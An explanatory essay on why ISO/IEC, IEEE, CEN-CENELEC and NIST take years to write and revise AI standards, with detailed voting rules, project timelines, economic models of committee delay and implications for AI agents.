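# Why consensus standards lag behind AI capabilities, and what this means for AI agents

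## What is a consensus standard, and who writes the ones for AI?

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set out shared terms, requirements and methods for building, buying, managing and testing AI systems. Most are written by committees in organisations that also write standards for products such as screw threads, batteries and wireless networks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. IEEE, an international association of engineers, has its own programme, as do the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. All of these organisations require broad agreement before they publish a standard, which usually takes years, while the capabilities of AI systems change within months. This gap has become a bigger problem since companies began to sell systems that can run programs, fill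 in forms and spend money as well as answer questions, because several of the main standards date from before such systems were common.

### Standards and consensus

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from 2004. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a strategy paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats it. Under this definition, a standard is a document that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus and approval by a body that outsiders recognise distinguish a standard from a company handbook, which also contains rules for repeated use.

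In the Directives that govern their committees, ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires the committee to try to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus need not be unanimous.

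In practice, the committee chair judges whether consensus exists, in consultation with the committee manager. When members object to a clause in a draft, the leadership first decides whether the opposition is sustained, which means that the objectors voiced it at a minuted meeting and that an important part of the interests concerned still maintains it. If the opposition is not sustained, the leadership records it and work continues. If it is, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but does not have to succeed. ISO/IEC state explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto, although the objectors can appeal. If the chair still doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating countries may be enough to move it forward. This process leaves much to the leadership's judgement, since the leadership also decides, case by case, whose interests count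 as concerned.

Most standards are voluntary. NIST expects organisations to adopt AI standards if they find them implementable and useful, but there are other reasons to follow a standard. A buyer can write one into a contract, which legally obliges the supplier to comply. A government department can do the same in a public tender, making compliance a condition of selling to the state. Organisations can also be certified, meaning that an independent auditor has checked them against the standard, so that each customer doesn't have to repeat the inspection.

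Laws can create even stronger pressure to follow standards. International standards have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Under the EU regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2012), products that follow certain European standards are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A tender or law that relies on a standard cannot work as intended until the standard exists, and if the standard becomes outdated, people are still held to it.

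### Four kinds of document

Many standards bear on AI. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a column for the professional association IAPP, Casovan cites a Canadian database with 420 relevant standards and a British one with more than 500, though both include older documents on data, privacy and cybersecurity. These standards serve very different purposes, and four kinds come up repeatedly in debates about AI.

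A vocabulary standard defines terms but doesn't require anyone to do anything. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers concepts and terminology. According to NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, it is meant to help a broad range of people understand the technology and to support the writers of other standards. If a vocabulary has no suitable term for a new kind of system, the committees that rely on it start at a disadvantage.

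ISO/IEC 42001, probably the best-known AI standard, is a management system standard. ISO/IEC (2021) define a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. The standard therefore applies to the organisation. A company can satisfy much of such a standard by having clear responsibilities, regular audits and a good record of its decisions, even if one of its products performs badly.

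ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, advises organisations on how to identify, assess and treat AI risks, and builds on ISO's general guidelines for risk management. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it gives advice rather than requirements, so an auditor has less to certify against.

A test method specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure a machine-learning model's performance at classification, such as how often it sorts an image or a message into the right category. Two laboratories that follow the same method should be able to compare their results, which they could not do if each chose its own measure.

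These documents will probably age at different rates, so a complaint that "AI standards" are out of date may be true of some kinds and not others. An instruction to assign responsibility for AI risks will probably still make sense when the systems change. A method for scoring a classifier may remain correct but be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a system can safely manage a bank account. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, an introduction for newcomers, notes that standards bodies generally review their documents at least every five years and that AI standards will probably need more frequent updates.

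### Who writes, and who votes

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. ISO dates its creation to 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. An archived ISO page shows that by December 2020 the committee had published six standards and had 31 participating and 16 observing countries. It has published many more since, and ISO now lists 59 of the committee's standards as contributing to the United Nations' development goals.

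Members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. Participating members also appoint experts to the working groups that draft the text. These experts act in a personal capacity, so an engineer may help to write a clause that their own country later votes against. Liaison organisations, including the European Commission, IEEE, the OECD and Consumers International, can see committee documents and appoint experts too, but cannot vote.

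Formal ballots are decided by counting votes rather than by judgement. Every national body may vote, whether or not it took part in the drafting. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The quarter rule can be harder to meet. If only 30 participating members vote, with 20 in favour and 10 against, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of the votes are against. Ten more favourable votes from other countries would reduce that share to a quarter, and the draft would pass.

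According to IEEE (2026), the voters on its standards are individuals or entities with an interest in the standard, and each project uses one type or the other. The *Standards Board Bylaws* of IEEE SA, IEEE's standards arm, admit companies, partnerships, government agencies and universities as entities. Individuals are supposed to act on their own qualifications and experience, but an entity's representative may be told how to vote. National governments have no special status in this system, and a large company can have a vote in its own name.

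That raises a concern about capture, and IEEE has rules to limit the risk. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, no single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voting group. If the Standards Board finds that one organisation dominates a project, the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with that organisation as one.

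IEEE also defines consensus more numerically. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and at least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. In a group of 100 with 75 returned ballots, 15 of them abstentions, 45 votes in favour meet the threshold. The drafters must still answer every comment and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters. The committee should then forward the draft even if some objectors remain unpersuaded, which IEEE SA justifies by citing an obligation to the majority to publish quickly.

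CEN and CENELEC use the national model, with members from European countries. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. For work that the European Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count, restricted to "Blue-type" members. If the two counts differ and discussion does not resolve the difference, the Blue-type members have the final say.

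A successful vote commits members to more at CEN or CENELEC than at ISO or IEC. ISO and IEC members may adopt an international standard nationally. CEN and CENELEC members normally have to adopt a European Standard unchanged and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. From the start of a project, they also accept a "standstill" that, with some exceptions, bars them from publishing a new national standard on the same subject. A slow European project can therefore delay national alternatives.

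### Why NIST is different

NIST, which is usually discussed alongside these bodies, is a US government agency within the Department of Commerce. Its best-known AI document is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 that followed from a 2020 law. NIST developed it through a request for information, several drafts for public comment, and workshops (NIST, 2025). More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the framework itself, but there was no consensus ballot.

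NIST decided what to publish, and the contributors had no votes, although NIST calls the process "consensus-driven" and they may well have had a large influence on the text. For its 2024 plan for engagement on standards, NIST released a draft in April, received 57 comments, revised the text, and had its own Editorial Review Board approve it in July. NIST and ISO produce different kinds of documents, so their speeds are not directly comparable. An agency can publish once it is satisfied with its own text, while ISO needs enough countries in favour. NIST also takes part in formal standards work, where it says the federal government is one participant among many, and its guidelines can be used in drafting a later standard.

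### Agents, static models and capability shifts

An AI agent is a system that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out with little human approval in between, usually by calling outside software such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Its actions have effects outside the conversation with the user. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar definition based on planning and autonomous action that affects real-world systems. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) quotes NIST on agents that work for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods.

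Under this definition, the same model can be an agent in one product and not in another. If a customer asks for a refund, a chatbot might draft a reply for an employee to check. An agent with access to the order database and the payment system could look up the purchase, issue the refund and send the email. The two products differ in the tools and permissions around the model, so testing only the model's answers would miss much of the difference.

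A static model is a trained model that an assessor assumes will keep the same parameters and uses from one assessment to the next. This assumption is reasonable when a bank trains a model to score loan applications, tests it, and runs the same version for the same purpose until the following year's test. It becomes harder to defend when a system keeps a memory of past work or gains a new tool after release.

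A capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do that is large enough to alter which risks or controls matter. Most improvements aren't that large. If a translation system makes fewer mistakes, the old tests and safeguards probably still apply. But if a system that used to recommend purchases can now make them, someone has to consider spending limits, proof of identity and how to reverse a payment.

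NIST's priorities give a rough idea of how quickly AI capabilities change. The summary of its July 2024 plan sorted topics for AI standards into three tiers, from those ready for standardisation, such as terminology and testing, to those that needed foundational research, such as explaining a model's outputs. Agents had no entry of their own. In February 2026, 19 months later, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a programme devoted to them. That is a short time for a standards committee, though NIST's priorities reflect attention as well as capability.

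A standard for AI can appear late, after people have come to depend on the systems it covers without an agreed way to manage or test them. It can also go out of date, because the systems keep changing while the text stays fixed until a committee agrees to change it.

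## How long do ISO/IEC, IEEE and NIST take to write and revise a document?

Under ISO's longest schedule, a committee has three years to turn an approved project into a published standard, and at least two AI projects have taken longer. IEEE took about five years to produce IEEE 7000, its standard on handling ethical concerns in system design. NIST, which doesn't have to win a ballot, finished its AI risk framework in 18 months and a supplement on generative AI in nine. Revision adds to the delay because a document can stay in force for years before anyone has to reconsider it.

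### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

In 2026, ISO and IEC announced a single new edition of their rules, the Directives, to replace the previous edition and three supplements from 5 October 2026. Nearly all the work on the AI standards now in print took place under the older rules, which had the same stages but some different voting periods and thresholds.

A committee can start with a preliminary item to study a subject that isn't ready for a standard. Under the new Directives, the item lapses if it hasn't become a formal proposal within 24 months. The proposal names a project leader and includes a first draft or at least an outline. Committee members have 12 weeks to vote on it, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must be in favour, whereas the older rules, as ISO summarised them, required a simple majority. In a committee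 the size of SC 42, at least five members must also nominate experts to do the work. If the proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, its proposer can ask for another four weeks to find more.

The official drafting period starts only when the proposal passes. It leaves out the time a committee has already spent on the subject, which can be more than two years.

The experts then write a working draft, with no deadline other than the limit on the whole project. When they agree on a text, it goes to the full committee, whose members have eight weeks to comment, or up to 16 if the chair allows. The secretariat then has four weeks to compile the comments. If members discuss the draft at a meeting and don't reach agreement, another draft follows within 12 weeks. The committee repeats this until the chair judges that there is consensus or the members abandon or postpone the project. The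 chair can skip the committee stage if the working group already agrees.

In the enquiry stage, which comes next, all the national bodies vote over 12 weeks under the two-thirds and one-quarter rules. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the chair can send it forward as a final draft or hold one more enquiry vote, lasting eight weeks. If it fails, the committee can revise the text and try again, return to an earlier stage, publish a technical specification (a type of document for subjects still under development) or cancel the project.

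National bodies have six weeks to vote on the final draft under the same double rule, down from two months under the older procedure. They can only accept or reject the text, because ISO/IEC do not permit technical changes to an approved final draft. If a country points out that a new kind of system has made a clause obsolete, ISO and IEC keep the comment for the next review. Publication follows within six weeks.

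Voting takes up a small part of the cycle. A project that needs one committee draft, one enquiry vote and one final vote is out for comment or ballot for 26 weeks. The steps around those votes can add another 54 weeks if every office uses its full allowance: four to compile comments, 16 to submit the enquiry draft, 16 to prepare the final text, 12 to send it out and six to publish it. Even a committee draft that meets no serious opposition could therefore take about 18 months to become a standard, not counting time to settle comments.

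### Planned times and limits

ISO has offered committees three tracks, of 18, 24 and 36 months. In a planning chart that predates the 2026 rules, ISO set the deadline for the enquiry draft at month 24 on the 36-month track and month 12 on the 24-month track. Both tracks then leave 12 months for translation, voting, comments and publication, so the 24-month track is shorter only because it halves the drafting time.

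Most committees seem to prefer the longest track, which is 36 months. In August 2026, ISO (2026) listed new proposals on subjects from stingless bees' honey to magnets for fusion reactors, and most of them were on this track. Some AI work was too, including a technical report on applying existing AI standards to uncrewed aircraft, which ISO registered on 11 August 2026 with a limit date of 11 August 2029. Even a technical report, which gives information but contains no requirements, can be scheduled to take three years.

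Under the new Directives, ISO and IEC will also automatically cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the final vote within 36. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and time spent on tests between laboratories doesn't count. The 36-month limit applies to the start of the approval stage, and circulation, voting and publication can take another 24 weeks. A standard could therefore meet the deadline and still be published almost 42 months after the project was approved, or almost 54 with the extension.

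ISO has long been trying to shorten its schedules. *TMB Communiqué No. 19*, a 2003 bulletin from ISO's management board, put the average development time for standards published in 2002 at 3.6 years. That was an improvement, though part of it may have come from how projects were counted, because committees had sometimes let an overdue project lapse and then re-entered it at a later stage. From September 2003, ISO made committees choose a schedule of 24, 36 or 48 months, and projects were automatically cancelled after five years instead of seven. By the time of the planning chart, ISO had dropped the 48-month schedule and added an 18-month one.

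### IEEE's ballots and NIST's drafts

An IEEE project begins with a project authorisation request, which sets out the scope and purpose of the proposed standard. A committee of the IEEE SA Standards Board reviews the request, and the Board decides whether to approve it. If it does, the working group has up to four years to develop the standard and can apply for more time.

When the draft is ready, a balloting group votes on it for at least 30 days, and the usual 75% thresholds apply. Any later rounds, for substantive changes or unresolved objections, can be as short as ten days, whereas a second enquiry vote at ISO takes eight weeks. The Standards Board then checks that the group followed the procedure and gives final approval.

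An IEEE standard normally stays active for ten years. If IEEE hasn't revised it by then, it becomes inactive, which means nobody is maintaining the text. A working group can start a revision sooner, but a standard on a fast-moving subject could go a decade without one and still count as active.

NIST's process has fewer fixed steps. For the *AI Risk Management Framework*, it issued a request for information in July 2021 to ask the public what the framework should cover. It published a concept paper in December, a first full draft in March 2022 and a second in August. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023.

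The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. An executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write it. NIST released a draft at the end of April 2024, took comments for about a month, and published the final version on 26 July, the last day allowed. NIST was building on a finished framework, so it would probably need more than nine months to write a document from scratch.

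NIST can revise its documents at any time but may not do so often. In the framework, it expected to hold a formal review with outside input no later than 2028, five years after publication. Five years is also the longest ISO waits before first reviewing a standard. NIST can also add a supplement without changing the main text, as it did with the profile.

### How long real projects took

The most recent evidence is ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. SC 27, the joint committee on security, wrote it. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a specialist website, dates the start of the work to 2022. ISO/IEC (2025) released the enquiry draft in April 2025, with public comments in Germany open until 9 July. The text reached the final-draft stage on 12 March 2026, according to an ISO/IEC (2026)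 listing, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October.

The last part of that schedule, from enquiry draft to publication, took about 18 months, while ISO's planning chart allows 12. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, seems to have moved faster at this stage. AI Standards Hub asked British readers for comments on the enquiry draft by 2 January 2023, and ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December, less than a year later. For ISO/IEC 27090, the equivalent wait after the German deadline was 15 months.

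The ISO/IEC group also includes two earlier AI standards. ISO/IEC published the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, on 19 July 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2022) and the risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, on 6 February 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The risk guidance took about 44 months from project approval to publication. The table shows actual times, and "start" means project approval for ISO/IEC and IEEE where the date is known.

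| Document | Start | Publication | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary | 2017 at the earliest, when SC 42 began | 19 July 2022 | at most 66 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk guidance | mid-2019 | 6 February 2023 | about 44 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | enquiry draft open for comment in 2022 | 18 December 2023 | at least 12, from the enquiry stage alone |
| ISO/IEC 27090, security threats | 2022 | 14 October 2026 | 45 to 57 |
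| IEEE 7000, ethics in system design | mid-2016 | September 2021 | about 62 |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | July 2021, request for information | January 2023 | 18 |
| NIST AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | October 2023, executive order | July 2024 | 9 |

The difference in starting points matters most for NIST, whose time is counted from a request for information. At that stage NIST is still asking what to write, so it is earlier in the process than an ISO project approval. If anything, the table therefore understates NIST's lead, though NIST needed only its own approval.

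ISO/IEC 23894 took almost exactly as long as the average standard published in 2002. Two projects are too few to show that ISO hasn't become faster since then, but neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor ISO/IEC 27090 met a 36-month schedule. Even if the official clock for ISO/IEC 27090 started as late as the last day of 2022, the project took more than 38 months to reach the final-draft stage. Under the new limit in the 2026 Directives, the committee would have needed an extension to continue it.

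These figures fit the experience of people who follow the work. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post written before the standard was published, says an ISO standard takes "about 3+ years" to prepare, agree and release. It adds that the project began the year ChatGPT appeared, and criticises the text for concentrating on deliberate attacks and giving little space to accidents or wider harms.

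But the drafters could keep adding material after 2022, for as long as the text was open. The published standard covers prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a model do something its operator didn't intend, along with the older problems of poisoned data and stolen models. A standard that took years to write can therefore still be current, depending on when the committee stopped making substantial changes.

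### How old a text can become

ISO and IEC officially freeze a standard's technical content at the final draft. In practice, the freeze probably comes closer to the enquiry draft, because the committee is supposed to have resolved every technical issue by then. Members can still propose changes with their enquiry votes, but a substantial change may require another vote and several more months. On the 36-month track, the enquiry draft is due at month 24, so the content is already about a year old when the standard is published.

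Each published standard has what ISO and IEC now call a stability date, until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, the committee can set this date no more than five years ahead. Before then, the committee must carry out a systematic review and decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw the standard. The AI vocabulary of July 2022 would therefore come up for review by the end of 2027, unless the committee acts sooner or an amendment changes the date.

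If a committee waits for this review before it starts a revision, the technical content will be nine years old when the new edition replaces it. The content froze 12 months before publication, the review comes 60 months after publication, and the revision takes another 36 months.

Nine years is the slow case, because a committee may start a revision whenever it thinks a change is necessary, even as early as the enquiry stage of the edition it wants to replace. If it began at month 24 and took 36 months again, the new edition would arrive at month 60. The old content would then be three years old, or two if the revision used the 24-month track. This would be demanding, since the experts would have to handle comments on one edition while drafting the next.

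Text can also go unrevised for much longer than nine years. Once a committee has confirmed a standard, ISO/IEC allow up to 12 years before the next stability date, with no limit on the number of confirmations. A text that passed its first review unchanged, waited 12 years for the second and then took three years to revise would contain 21-year-old material. The rules permit this, though a committee would have to be very inattentive to let it happen to an AI standard. Only the first edition is guaranteed the five-year cycle that people often associate with standards.

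Smaller changes do little to get around this. ISO and IEC can issue a correction for an error that might lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely, but not to update outdated information. A clarification can explain a requirement but not change it. An amendment can change part of the text, but it must go through the same drafting and voting stages as a revision, and the rest of the document stays closed to comment. It also leads to a new stability date for the whole document, so amending one part may postpone the review of everything else.

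### Agent projects at the end of 2026

The AI vocabulary shows how long an update can take. The first edition is still listed as current (ISO/IEC, 2022), and the committee has chosen to amend it piece by piece. The committee registered an amendment on 27 October 2023, 15 months after the first edition was published, and circulated a committee draft a year later (ISO/IEC, 2024). The enquiry draft covers generative AI and has a voting period of 25 August to 17 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

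By the end of that vote, the vocabulary had been in use for 40 months without the new material, and ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. Much of the delay came after the committee had noticed the problem. The amendment took about 25 months to get from registration to the end of the enquiry vote, even though an amendment needs agreement on only part of a document.

ISO/IEC (2025) registered a second amendment on 26 October 2025. The listing does not state its subject, so it may or may not deal with agents. The Directives allow a standard only two separate amendments, so if the committee finishes both and later wants to change the vocabulary again, it will have to publish a new edition of the whole document.

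Work on testing is at an earlier stage. Singapore announced a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 on 20 April 2026, at the start of an SC 42 meeting (InDiplomacy, 2026). The proposal covers benchmarking, which compares different systems' scores on the same tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Both are useful for agents, but the proposal's stated subject is generative AI in general.

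The title of ISO/NP 26983 describes a framework for managing "agent trustworthiness", but that isn't enough to count it as an AI agent standard. The project belongs to the committee on distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains, and ISO's August list doesn't indicate whether the agents are AI systems. IEEE has authorised P3394, a project on an interface for agents built on large language models. An interface standard helps different products work together, which is a separate problem from deciding what an agent should be allowed to do.

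Study Group 17 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes security standards. In December 2025 the group told SC 42 about a new work item, "Landscape of Trust Framework for Agentic AI", in ITU-T's *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025). The work item's title suggests a survey of existing approaches, which would help later drafters but wouldn't give a company requirements to meet.

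The group's plans go further than that survey. ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* describes work on digital identities for agents, so that other systems can tell which agent they are dealing with and who is accountable for it. The group was also setting up a team on AI security and had scheduled workshops for March and June 2026, the second alongside its plenary meeting. Its chair, Arnaud Taddei, wants a complete trust framework with a control layer that keeps humans involved. He compares the scale of the task to that of developing the OSI model, the scheme of network layers that standards bodies produced four decades ago.

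Taddei expected a wave of agent-based products within "a few months" and warned that "we have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner". If SC 42 approved a project in December 2026 to write requirements for agents, the 36-month track would lead to publication in December 2029. The committee would have to settle most of the technical content by December 2028.

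## Why does agreement take so long, and what does the time buy?

Comment periods and ballots take up only a small part of an ISO project. Most of the time goes to drafting, waiting for meetings and settling disagreements. A standards body can shorten some of this by changing its rules, but it can't use rules to fill a gap in the science or make competing companies want the same thing. Defenders of slow consensus also think much of the time is well spent.

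### Ballots, comments and meetings

Ballot periods are the easiest part to cut, but cutting them saves little time. ISO and IEC recently shortened their final vote by less than three weeks. Abolishing it would save another six weeks, out of about 156 on the 36-month track.

Comments are harder to plan for, because nobody knows in advance how many objections will come in or how hard they will be to resolve. In late 2025, JTC 21, the European AI committee, presented a calendar that sets strict time limits for this work, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (ETUC, 2025). Time limits can stop a committee from arguing indefinitely, but they may leave objections unresolved. When CEN and CENELEC (2025) let some drafts skip the formal vote, they said that comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

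Meetings can also be far apart, so a proposal that isn't ready for one may have to wait months for the next. Study Group 17, the ITU's security group, scheduled one meeting for December 2025 (ITU, *AI Standards for Global Impact*) and a plenary for June 2026. In July 2026, ITU announced a new group on trust and identity for AI agents, with its first meeting set for November and its second for January 2027 (ITU, 2026). More frequent online meetings would probably help, but they would take more of the experts' already scarce time.

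Standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who write the text, so progress depends on what their employers allow or what they can do in their spare time. Many are also new to the work. A presentation in a 2025 Council of the European Union document reports that a large number of experts joined the European AI committee with no experience of drafting standards. Grants and training could help with these problems, but changing the voting rules would not.

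### Missing science and competing interests

A test method is only useful as a standard if independent laboratories can follow it and get consistent results. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so laboratories need to agree on how much variation is acceptable. They can make the outputs repeatable by fixing random seeds and software versions, but the test then no longer resembles a real service, where loads change and updates are frequent.

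Bisconti and Galisai propose testing whether the measured property is stable, rather than expecting identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the random seeds for a baseline measurement, vary the conditions in controlled ways, and report how much the result changes. A committee could write this procedure today, but setting a limit on acceptable change would have to wait for evidence, and the limit would differ between, say, content moderation and medical diagnosis. Where nobody knows the right limit, they suggest that a standard could require companies to release a system in stages and monitor it for harm.

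Commercial conflict is another cause, and here there is a numerical estimate. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, modelled a committee in which each member backs their own design and the designs improve from round to round. In each round, the member with the best design asks the others to accept it, and can offer concessions such as cheap patent licences. A member whose design would lose accepts if

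π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

Here x is the quality of the proposed design, and π(x, 0) is what a standard of that quality is worth to a member whose design has lost. The winner gives up b as a concession to that member, who gains a fraction γ of it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The right-hand side, βV, is the value of holding out for another round.

Some delay is worthwhile in this model, because the next round may produce a better design. The committee takes too long only if members benefit privately from winning and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers (γ is below 1). Both conditions seem likely when companies have already built products around their own designs.

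To test the model, Simcoe used records from 1993 to 2003 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF also publishes documents that it doesn't endorse as standards. These go through the same publication process but give companies much less to fight over, so they show how long publication takes without a conflict. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with a standard taking 7.8 days longer to produce. Private-sector participation grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months.

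The figure may not apply to AI guidance, which has less effect than a network protocol on which products succeed. But it suggests that the same organisation, with much the same procedures, can slow down when more money is at stake.

Rules can help a little with this kind of delay. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Backers of a good proposal can wait longer, so the delay helps select better proposals. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on the usual process, even without knowing which proposal is better. ISO's committee chairs already have a limited form of this power, since they can judge that opposition is not sustained and move on.

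### The Oxford interviews on fairness

Some disagreements have no technical answer. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in June 2025, looks at what standards can do about fairness in large language models. It draws on 50 semi-structured interviews with experts from standards bodies, from rival organisations such as business consortia, and from the governments and companies that use standards. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees with varied views, partly because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some of these people "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

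The interviewees broadly agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, but many doubted that standards bodies could settle what fairness is. For example, under the US four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. If a hiring system shortlists 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, which falls below the threshold. One interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the UK. Better measurement can't resolve that conflict, because the two countries could agree on every number and still disagree about what the law should allow. Standards bodies can avoid the question, as a 2021 ISO/IEC report did by treating bias as a special case of an accuracy problem.

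Unequal participation was another concern. SC 42 has grown to 45 participating countries, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But members from the Global South often abstained, and small companies and civil society groups struggled to keep up. One interviewee compared people on Big Tech salaries who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who can barely manage five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is over half of a 36-month project.

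Efforts to include more people also slowed the work. Many couldn't attend consistently, so new arrivals reopened subjects the committee had nearly agreed on. A rule against reopening old questions would mostly affect the people the committee had just invited.

Interviewees also reported that few organisations use most international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 one of the exceptions. Business consortia and government AI safety institutes are faster to publish documents that serve a similar purpose. Committees designed many existing bias standards for systems that classify people or things, not for systems that write text.

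Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and leave "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models, to faster organisations. The formal bodies would write standards for processes and management, and the faster organisations would supply the technical detail. For example, a formal standard might require a company to test its model for dangerous behaviour, while a consortium or safety institute maintained the tests.

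The interviews are good evidence of how insiders see the process, but Roberts and Ziosi studied a single topic and did not intend it to represent all of AI. Their division of labour also shifts some of the difficulty to writing and checking the test. If a consortium of AI companies writes the test, it decides much of what the formal standard means in practice, and someone has to check that the test isn't too easy. The links that such a system would need are only partly in place. The consortium MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committees, but the safety institutes' ties to those committees appear weak.

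### The case for slowness, and the case against

The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defends the time that standards take. It argues that consulting a broad range of people and reaching consensus produces better technical solutions and builds public trust and legitimacy, especially in fields like health, justice and education. Regulators can then cite the resulting standard instead of writing their own technical rules. A company that sells in 40 countries may well find it worth waiting two years for one standard that all of them accept.

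A long review can also protect against corporate capture. ISO and IEC have a faster route, the Publicly Available Specification, which lets an outside organisation submit a document it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts increase the risk of capture because fewer people scrutinise the text.

The other main argument is that practice needs time to settle. In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) discuss agents that control robots, vehicles and medical devices. The models and tools inside these machines change within days or weeks, while the machines can stay in service for decades. If a committee fixes the interfaces too early, its mistakes may become almost impossible to remove. But Morabito and Tatipamula are equally worried about proprietary systems, so they argue as much against doing nothing as against moving too fast.

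The claim about capture is the weakest of these. A long process makes it harder for one company to push a text through, but it also favours companies that can afford to keep attending. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that large multinationals dominate standards work because it is lengthy and technical. ICC itself concedes that standards work is often slow compared with AI development, and that some participants use it to advance their own policy or trade interests.

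The argument against moving slowly is that companies don't wait for agreement. *AI Protocols* (May 2025), an IETF draft on the technical needs of agents, listed protocols led by Anthropic, Google and Cisco and noted that they might become the foundation of the next wave of internet communication. Once developers have built on a company's specification, a committee that arrives later has to copy it or persuade them to switch. Waiting for broad agreement then lets a few firms make most of the decisions without a vote.

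A company's head start doesn't always last. Morabito and Tatipamula cite QUIC, a protocol for moving data across the internet that began at Google and became a general internet standard after years of committee work and significant redesign. A committee can later improve a company's design if the company is willing to give up control.

### OSI and TCP/IP

Both sides can find support in the earlier contest between Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) and TCP/IP. OSI was a family of standards for connecting computers that ISO developed from the late 1970s. TCP/IP, which the internet now runs on, came from research for the US Department of Defense. The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013).

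ISO approved the OSI project in 1977, after a proposal from the British computer industry. Its supporters wanted an open alternative to the closed systems of IBM and the telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries came to the first plenary in 1978. IBM also took part, and according to John Day, a member of the US delegation, its representatives skilfully exploited the other delegates' disputes. The computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data independently, while the telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The committees included both options instead of choosing one, which made OSI larger and more complicated. ISO published the basic seven-layer model in 1984, and the detailed standards followed.

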